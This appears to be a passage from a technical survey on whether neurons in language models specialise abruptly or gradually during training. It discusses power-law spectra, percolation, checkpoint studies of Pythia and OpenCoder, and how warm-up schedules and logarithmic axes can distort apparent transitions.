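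The other reason is that some weight vectors may be much longer than others. If a group's vectors are all perpendicular, the eigenvalues are their squared lengths, up to a constant. A group that mixes long and short vectors then has a wide spectrum even though its neurons' weight vectors share no directions. Selecting neurons by influence may well produce such a mixture, because influence depends partly on the length of the output weights. Rescaling every vector to length one before the calculation would remove this effect.

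Even for whole layers, researchers disagree about whether the tails are power laws. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) calculated the Hill exponent, an estimate of the power-law exponent, of trained image classifiers for many tail lengths. If the tail followed a power law, the estimate would stay the same over a wide range of tail lengths. In most of the networks it didn't, and goodness-of-fit tests also gave evidence against a power law. They also found that most of the spectrum still looked random after training, with the learned information concentrated in the few largest singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues).

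Martin and Hinrichs suggest that researchers who report negative results of this kind probably failed to estimate the exponent and the start of the tail together, and that a wrong starting point can hide a power law. This is a fair concern, but it applies less to a method that tries many starting points. Martin and Hinrichs also acknowledge that real spectra often have two starting points that fit almost equally well, which makes any single exponent less certain.

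### Power laws without criticality

If the tails are power laws after all, random multiplication is one of several ways to get them without a critical point. For example, suppose a number doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step, and 1 is added after each change. The number usually stays small, but runs of doubling occasionally make it very large. In the long run, the chance that it exceeds a large value t falls roughly as 1/t, which is a power law. If the probability of doubling is 1/4, the chance falls roughly as 1/t^1.6. Any probability of doubling between 0 and 1/2 gives a power law, so it doesn't have to be tuned to a specific value.

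Training multiplies weights by random factors in a similar way, since each step uses a different batch of text. But Hodgkinson and colleagues doubt that this explains the spectra, because it should make the individual weights heavy-tailed. In trained networks, the eigenvalues are heavy-tailed but the weights aren't.

The data are another possible source. Word frequencies follow a power law, so neurons that serve different words could differ in influence in a similar way. Data can also have power-law correlations that pass into the weights, though Hodgkinson and colleagues note that different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents, so the data can't be the whole explanation. In their own model, heavy tails result from correlations in the data, low randomness late in training, and less random eigenvectors. The tail gets heavier gradually as the structure increases.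 Mahoney, who co-founded the heavy-tail theory, is one of the three researchers behind this model.

*Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) lists further causes of power-law spectra. For example, the shape of ReLU gives a power-law spectrum to the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime. Images and sounds whose strength varies as a power of frequency also produce power-law spectra. The optimiser can be a cause too. In teacher-student experiments described in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026), large training steps first created a spike and later a heavy tail, with no randomness from batches.

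Unlike these alternatives, criticality predicts shared exponents. In physics, very different systems have the same exponents at their critical points, a property called universality. The rare-token exponents range from 1.57 to 4.30. In GPT-2 Large, the exponent is 3.30 for the boosting neurons and 1.84 for the suppressing neurons, although both groups are in the same layer. Some of this spread is probably estimation error, but nothing in the table suggests a shared value.

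### Correlated neurons as a percolating network

Percolation is the sudden appearance of a connected path through a random system, as when water finds a way through porous rock. The simplest version starts with n points and links each pair with probability c/n, so that each point has about c links. If c is below 1, all the clusters are tiny. Above 1, one giant cluster contains a fixed share S of the points, where

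S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S is 0.18 when c is 1.1 and 0.58 when c is 1.5. S grows from zero without a jump, so percolation is a second-order transition, with S as the order parameter and c as the control parameter.

Chuanbo Liu and Jin Wang, who did not take part in the rare-token studies, apply this idea to training in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025). They trained three-layer networks of 30 to 1,010 neurons to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set. At each stage, they measured the correlation between every pair of neurons and linked the pairs whose correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

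Neurons became correlated within about 10 steps and formed an extensive network by about step 100. By step 200,000 the network had become smaller and more compact. The overall strength of the correlations peaked at step 37, but Liu and Wang put the transition at step 100, where the rapid change ends. By then the loss had fallen from more than 2.2 to less than 0.4. Random guessing among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3, close to the starting value.

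Liu and Wang argue that strengthening correlations add links until a giant cluster forms, as in percolation. Several measures of the network peak at nearly the same time for every correlation threshold from 0.5 to 1, so the effect doesn't come from choosing 0.5. The susceptibility, which measures the typical size of all clusters except the largest, also jumps. They conclude that this is a second-order phase transition.

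This is a better match to physics than the derivative argument, because the share of neurons in the largest cluster is a genuine order parameter. But Liu and Wang report that the transition "gradually diminishes for larger models", which they attribute to the limited number of neurons. A true phase transition gets sharper as the system grows. In the random network of n points, the change from tiny clusters to a giant one happens over a range of c about n^(−1/3) wide, which is about 0.1 for a thousand points and 0.01 for a million.

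The size of the largest cluster is also a problem for the claim of criticality. At the threshold of the random network, the largest cluster contains only about n^(2/3) of the n points, so its share falls from about 10% of a thousand points to 1% of a million. Liu and Wang find that, at step 100, the largest cluster grows in proportion to the number of neurons. They take this as a sign of criticality, but it is what one would find past the threshold, where the largest cluster keeps a constant share.

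Liu and Wang's results suggest a possible reply. They compared all the network sizes at step 100, but they also found that the weights of larger networks change more slowly early in training, which may delay the transition. If so, the networks were at different distances from their thresholds at step 100. Large networks also end training with the most connections, so increasing size may eliminate the later shrinking of the network rather than its sudden growth. Testing this would require locating the peak separately for each size and checking whether the rise before it gets sharper as size increases.

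Some details are hard to check because Liu and Wang have not yet released their methods. For example, they report that the Frobenius norm of the correlation matrix grows as M^(3/2), where M is the number of neurons. By the usual definition this norm cannot exceed M, so they must have defined or scaled it differently.

They also find power laws, including one for the sizes of the smallest subnetworks that can recognise each digit. Its exponent is about 1.5, which matches the exponent for avalanches of activity in animal brains. But the distribution pools every digit and every training set-up, and larger networks have larger subnetworks, so its shape depends partly on which network sizes the researchers chose to train.

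### Testing whether a change sharpens with size

Physicists check for sharpening with finite-size scaling, in which they measure the same order parameter in systems of several sizes. At a true transition, the width of the change shrinks and the fluctuations near the threshold grow, both as predictable powers of the system size. The curves for all sizes therefore coincide after rescaling.

Nobody seems to have done this for neuron specialisation in a transformer. The Pythia models would be a natural starting point, since their MLP layers range from 2,048 to 20,480 neurons. However, larger Pythia models are often deeper as well as wider, so either difference could explain a sharper curve. The original suite also has only one run per size, so it can't be used to measure fluctuations between runs. A cleaner experiment would train models that differ only in width, with several random seeds each,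 and track one measure of specialisation across closely spaced checkpoints in all of them.

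## Gradual or abrupt in real transformers

Finite-size scaling would take new training runs, but saved checkpoints allow a simpler test. Researchers can follow the same neurons from one checkpoint to the next and see how quickly they specialise. Studies of this kind have mostly found both fast and slow changes in the same model. A model's abilities often change early and quickly, while the neurons behind them keep changing for much longer.

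### A neuron for German text

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, searched every checkpoint of Pythia-70M for neurons whose activation separates German text from English. They scored each neuron with F1, a measure that is 1 for a perfect detector and lower if the neuron misses German text or fires on English. 229 neurons reached an F1 of 0.85 at some point in training.

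Most of these detectors appeared around checkpoint 10, when the model also rapidly improved at predicting English, German and a set of three-token German phrases. Checkpoint 10 is step 512 if the researchers numbered Pythia's checkpoints in order from 0. Most of the detectors were gone by checkpoint 15, and ablating them had no noticeable effect on the loss.

Neuron 669 in layer 3 was an exception. Its F1 for recognising German was 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Fixing its activation at its average on English text raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100. The neuron could therefore recognise German long before the model relied on it much. Its specialisation would look fast in a study that measured only selectivity, but gradual in one that measured only influence on the loss.

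Much of the German neuron's influence came through neurons in later layers that complete German phrases. These neurons completed the phrases without the German neuron at first, but gradually came to depend on it. By the end of training, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on the phrases. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, one built from parts that already existed. It didn't lower the loss as it formed, and they aren't sure why it formed. They chose phrases that depend strongly on the German neuron, so other phrases may behave differently.

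Short-lived specialists also appear in image classifiers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a ResNet-50, a standard image network, through training. In its early and middle layers, neurons that favour one class of image became common in the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and much rarer over the next few. Penalising this selectivity from the start harmed final accuracy, but penalising it from epoch 5 made little difference. Early specialists can therefore be useful even if they don't last, although the short-lived German detectors in Pythia hardly affected the loss.

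### Grammar: fast to learn, slow to settle

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds. A model had to prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and it got credit only if both were right. At step 512, every model scored below 2%. At step 2,000, the median Pythia-410M model scored 96.9% and Pythia-1B scored 99.0%.

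The neurons responsible kept changing after that. The researchers looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position that accounted for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. In Pythia-1B, this group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 were still in the group at the end of training. Two attention heads passed the information on early in training, but a different head did so later.

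*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement so far, covering 147,456 neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, and 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for". Wilam defined the carriers of each piece as the 5% of neurons (7,373) that responded most strongly to it compared with the same token in another role. To estimate the noise, Wilam identified each set of carriers twice, using different prompts, and the two versions shared 84% of their neurons.

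The results show three different speeds:

- Performance settled quickly. Where Python's grammar determines the next token, the loss stopped falling within the first 4% of training.
- The model's reliance on the current carriers grew throughout. Removing them raised this loss by more than removing a random set of the same size did. The difference was 0.06 at the first checkpoint, 0.25 after 4% of training and 0.40 at the end.
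- The set of carriers never settled. Late in training, about 30% of the carriers changed over 20,000–30,000 steps, on top of the change expected from noise.

Wilam tested whether the method could detect settling by inserting artificial examples into the data. The method detected over 99% of the abrupt examples and gave no false alarms. It also detected gradual settling in the first quarter of training, but not in the second half.

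These neurons move in and out of their roles. When a neuron left a set of carriers, it later returned in 57% of cases, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set at the same time. Wilam describes the set in use at any moment as a changing sample from a lasting pool of neurons able to do the job.

This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues, who found a stable core of neurons, but a small core could stay in place while most of the neurons around it changed. Yao and colleagues looked at a few dozen neurons with the largest effect on one task, whereas Wilam's sets contain thousands of neurons chosen by how they respond. Even the narrowest set, the top 1%, has about 1,475.

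There is similar evidence from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), the importance of neurons in OLMoE had a median correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints but only 0.34 between the first and last, so many small changes added up to a large one.

None of this shows how the neurons first specialised, because Wilam's earliest checkpoint is at step 1,000. By then, for 167 of the 169 pieces of grammar, 5% of the neurons already accounted for at least half of the squared response. If the responses followed a bell curve, those 5% would account for about a quarter.

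### Features and tasks

*Triple Phase Transitions* makes the strongest claim that neurons specialise abruptly. It measures how well the right answers to multiple-choice questions predict each neuron's activation in several models with about 7 billion parameters. In its discussion, it says that neurons important to certain tasks "emerge abruptly" in later layers. But its neuron-by-neuron results for OLMo-2 come from only three checkpoints, and it describes the scores as rising "progressively". The paper therefore provides good evidence that neurons become more task-specific, but little evidence that they do so suddenly.

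It is also unclear what these neurons specialise in. Neurons' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated at 0.86 with their scores on ARC, a science test, but at only 0.03 with their scores on CommonsenseQA. One possible reason is the answer format. MMLU and ARC questions usually have four options and CommonsenseQA questions have five, so some neurons may respond to the position of the answer instead of the subject.

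*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracked features instead of neurons. A crosscoder is a network that learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once, so researchers can check whether a feature in one checkpoint also exists in another. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement tests rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between steps 64 and 2,000. In OLMo-1B, the changes were more spread out, and activations kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off.

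The importance of individual features rose and fell during training. One feature in Pythia-1B responds to "man", mostly as a noun. Of its total importance across three checkpoints, 52% was at step 512, 1% at step 2,000 and 46% at the end of training. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations had shifted, and compared at most three at a time, so their method shows which features differ before and after a shift, but not how quickly each one changed.

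Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, changed the model to make specialisation easier to follow. In most layers, they kept only the 64 largest entries of the layer's output and set the rest to zero. Each entry then behaves somewhat like a neuron, and they call it one, but these are not MLP neurons. The most selective entries became more selective as training went on. One of them responded to "work" only in the lower layers for the first 1,000 steps, and later did so in nearly all layers. This looks gradual, but it is a single example.

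### Modular addition

Modular addition, a much simpler task, shows how a sudden improvement can hide gradual change. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a fraction of all possible sums. It soon got every training example right but failed on the unseen sums. Much later, its accuracy on them rose sharply, a pattern known as grokking.

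The researchers found that the trained model did the sums by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies. They then checked earlier stages of training and found that this method had been developing steadily while test accuracy was flat. Test accuracy jumped when training removed most of the memorised answers, which had been overriding the general method.

Accuracy can rise suddenly because it depends on a threshold. Suppose the general method's score for the right answer grows steadily from 0 to 10. The model gets a question right when this score is higher than the interference from memorised answers, which varies between questions with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Accuracy is then 2% when the score is 5 and 98% when it is 7, so nearly all of the improvement happens during one fifth of the score's growth.

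The neurons in such models seem to settle on their frequencies gradually too. He and colleagues, who study a small network without attention on this task, prove that in a simplified version, if all the frequencies in a neuron start at equal strength, the eventual winner takes the lead immediately and never loses it. The lead then widens without any moment when the neuron switches to its frequency, so the point in training at which the neuron counts as settled depends on how large a lead one requires.

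### When the output lags behind

The readout, the learned matrix that turns a transformer's final vector into a score for every token, can also make learning look sudden. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the readout through training in three Pythia models, combining six measures of how much it changed between checkpoints. The combined measure peaked between steps 512 and 1,600 in all three models. In a fourth model, OLMo-2-7B, it peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but this peak was not clearly stronger than chance.

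The Pythia window overlaps with the period in which Yao and colleagues' models learned agreement. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier reading the final vector could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. So agreement appears suddenly partly because the readout learns to use information that was already there. The neurons that supply this information may have specialised earlier, and perhaps more slowly, than the model's answers suggest.

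### Logarithmic time axes

Training plots often use a logarithmic time axis, which gives steps 10 to 100 as much room as steps 10,000 to 100,000. This helps show early training, but it can make a gradual change look like a transition.

Take a quantity that grows as

1 − e^(−t/1,000)

where t is the training step. It grows fastest at step 0 and more slowly ever after, so it has no sudden start. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 100,000, however, it stays below 10% for the first two fifths of the plot. It then climbs from 10% to 90% between steps 105 and 2,303, which takes up about a quarter of the axis. The result is an S-shaped curve that seems to take off at around step 100.

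Plotting against checkpoint number has a similar effect for Pythia, because the first 11 checkpoints are much closer together than the rest. A quantity that grew by the same amount at every step would look flat at first and then bend upwards around checkpoint 10. Quirke and colleagues see the joint jump at that point, if they numbered the checkpoints this way. The bend can't explain the whole jump, since the loss did fall a long way early in training, but it makes the start of the jump look sharper.

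A logarithmic axis also compresses late training. *Triple Phase Transitions* plots its results against the logarithm of the token count, and its third phase starts at around 300 billion tokens. OLMo-2's last checkpoint is at 3,896 billion, so this "transition" covers over 90% of training.

### Sparse checkpoints

Widely spaced checkpoints can make a slow change look sudden. They can also miss a change if a neuron takes on a role and loses it before the next checkpoint.

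| Study | What the researchers followed | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Quirke and colleagues | German-text neurons | Doubling up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| Wilam | Carriers of Python grammar | 35, at least 1,000 steps apart, starting at step 1,000 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Features in Pythia-1B | Steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 |
| *Triple Phase Transitions* | Task scores of OLMo-2 neurons | After 302, 1,259 and 3,896 billion tokens |

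*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) compares Pythia checkpoints 10,000 steps apart and finds that an unusual group of neurons in the second MLP layer starts and stops learning faster than others. All of warm-up, the readout's reorganisation, the learning of agreement, and the rise and fall of most German detectors happen between the first two checkpoints. The study also picked its neurons at the final checkpoint, so it leaves out any that were unusual only earlier in training.

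Even 1,000 steps between checkpoints can be too long to date a change. Between the first two checkpoints in Wilam's data, the responses to a piece of grammar changed by 8.6 times the noise. After 4% of training, neighbouring checkpoints still differed by 3.6 times the noise. More closely spaced checkpoints would therefore help to date the changes, but more precise measurements at the same checkpoints would not help much.

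### Learning-rate warm-up

Most training runs start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. In Pythia this takes 1,430 steps, or 1% of training. Quirke and colleagues suggest that warm-up may explain why so many abilities appeared together in their model. The readout's window also contains the end of warm-up.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If the learning rate rises linearly, step 715 moves the weights about half as far as a step at the full rate. By summed learning rate, the first 512 steps equal about 92 full-rate steps, and steps 512 to 1,600 equal about 793, nearly nine times as many. At a constant learning rate, the second period would have only about twice as many as the first. Any ability that needs a certain amount of weight movement is therefore likely to appear in this window, so unrelated abilities can seem to arrive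 together.

He, Shen and colleagues tested this by training small models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warm-up did not change the checkpoint at which a typical readout feature peaked, but the test could easily have missed an effect. Halving the warm-up roughly doubles the learning rate at each early step. In the same experiments, it took a fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate to move the peak by one checkpoint, from step 128 to 64 or from 64 to 32. A doubling might therefore move it by only half a checkpoint, which the test couldn't detect. They also ran each setting only once.

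Other schedules can cause similar problems. The TopK models had a warm-up of 2,000 steps, and Takahashi and colleagues introduced the limit of 64 entries gradually over the first 4,000 steps, so some of the early increase in selectivity could come from these schedules. In OpenCoder, the first checkpoint falls halfway through a 2,000-step warm-up. In a separate branch of that model's training, the learning rate fell and the carriers changed more slowly for all 169 pieces of grammar. However, the training data changed at the same moment, so Wilam couldn't tell which change was responsible.

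### How jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Specialisation could be abrupt for each neuron and gradual for the whole network if the neurons specialise at different times. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, published a theory in May in which this happens as the amount of data grows. They study a wide teacher-student model in which the teacher's neurons, which they call features, have different output weights. The student can learn feature i only if

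(N/d) × v_i² / (noise + error) > threshold

where N is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs, v_i is the feature's output weight and "error" is the student's current error. As N grows, the features cross the threshold one after another, starting with the strongest. Each time, the overlap between student and teacher jumps. If the activation function has only a cubic part, their formula gives a jump from 0 to about 0.65.

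The effect on the loss is easy to work out in a simplified example. Suppose feature i contributes 1/i² to the loss until the student learns it and nothing afterwards. After n features, the remaining loss is

1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + 1/(n+3)² + …

This is close to the area under the curve 1/x² from n onwards, which is 1/n.

| Features learned | Loss left | 1/n | Fall in loss from the latest feature |
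|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.395 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.01 | 1% |

The first few jumps would be obvious on a plot of the loss. The hundredth lowers the loss by only 1%, which would be hard to see among random differences between batches. The whole curve looks like a smooth power law, although it consists entirely of jumps.

With these importances, feature i needs roughly i² times as much data as the first. Quadrupling the data doubles the number of learned features and halves the loss. In the full theory, learned features also contribute some error, but this doesn't change the power law.

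The same thing can happen over training time. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) analyses a student that sees each example once. If the teacher's output weights are proportional to 1/p, where p is a neuron's rank, the student learns neuron p at a time roughly proportional to p, and the loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of training steps.

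It is uncertain how much of Nguyen and Barbier's theory applies to transformers. The jumps it predicts require an activation function with no quadratic part, such as tanh. ReLU and GELU both have a quadratic part, and ReLU gives no transition in a single-feature version of the model. The derivation isn't rigorous, and the simulations used to check the overlaps started with the learnable features already in place. Student networks trained with Adam approximately followed the predicted power laws, but they failed to learn about 5% of the weakest features. The theory also assumes that features don't interact, whereas features in a language model often build on one another.

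### The missing measurement

To find out whether a transformer's neurons specialise in abrupt jumps at different times, researchers would have to measure each neuron separately. They would choose a set of features in advance, score every neuron on each feature at closely spaced checkpoints, and record when each specialising neuron's score rises and how long the rise takes. If a typical neuron took 200 steps but the rises were spread over 10,000 steps, the average across neurons would change gradually even though each neuron changed abruptly. The change would be gradual in both the average and the individual neurons if a typical neuron took 10,000 steps.

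The count would also have to include neurons that lose their roles, since Wilam found that many later regain them. Selecting only neurons that are specialised at the end of training would make specialisation look more orderly than it is.

No study seems to have tracked individual neurons in a transformer closely enough to show whether each one specialises gradually or abruptly. Quirke and colleagues came closest for the start of training, with scores for 229 individual neurons, but the Pythia models they used have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Wilam followed far more neurons, but the measurements begin after the carriers have formed, and they track which neurons belong to a set, not how each neuron's response rises. In Liu and colleagues' ranked curves, the top group grows gradually, but this could come from many small changes or from a few neurons changing abruptly, one after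 another.

A small model would be enough for the experiment. Saving a 160-million-parameter model every 10 steps for the first 2,000 steps would produce 200 checkpoints, about 64 gigabytes in total at two bytes per weight. Repeating the run with several warm-up lengths would show whether the time at which neurons specialise shifts with the learning-rate schedule.
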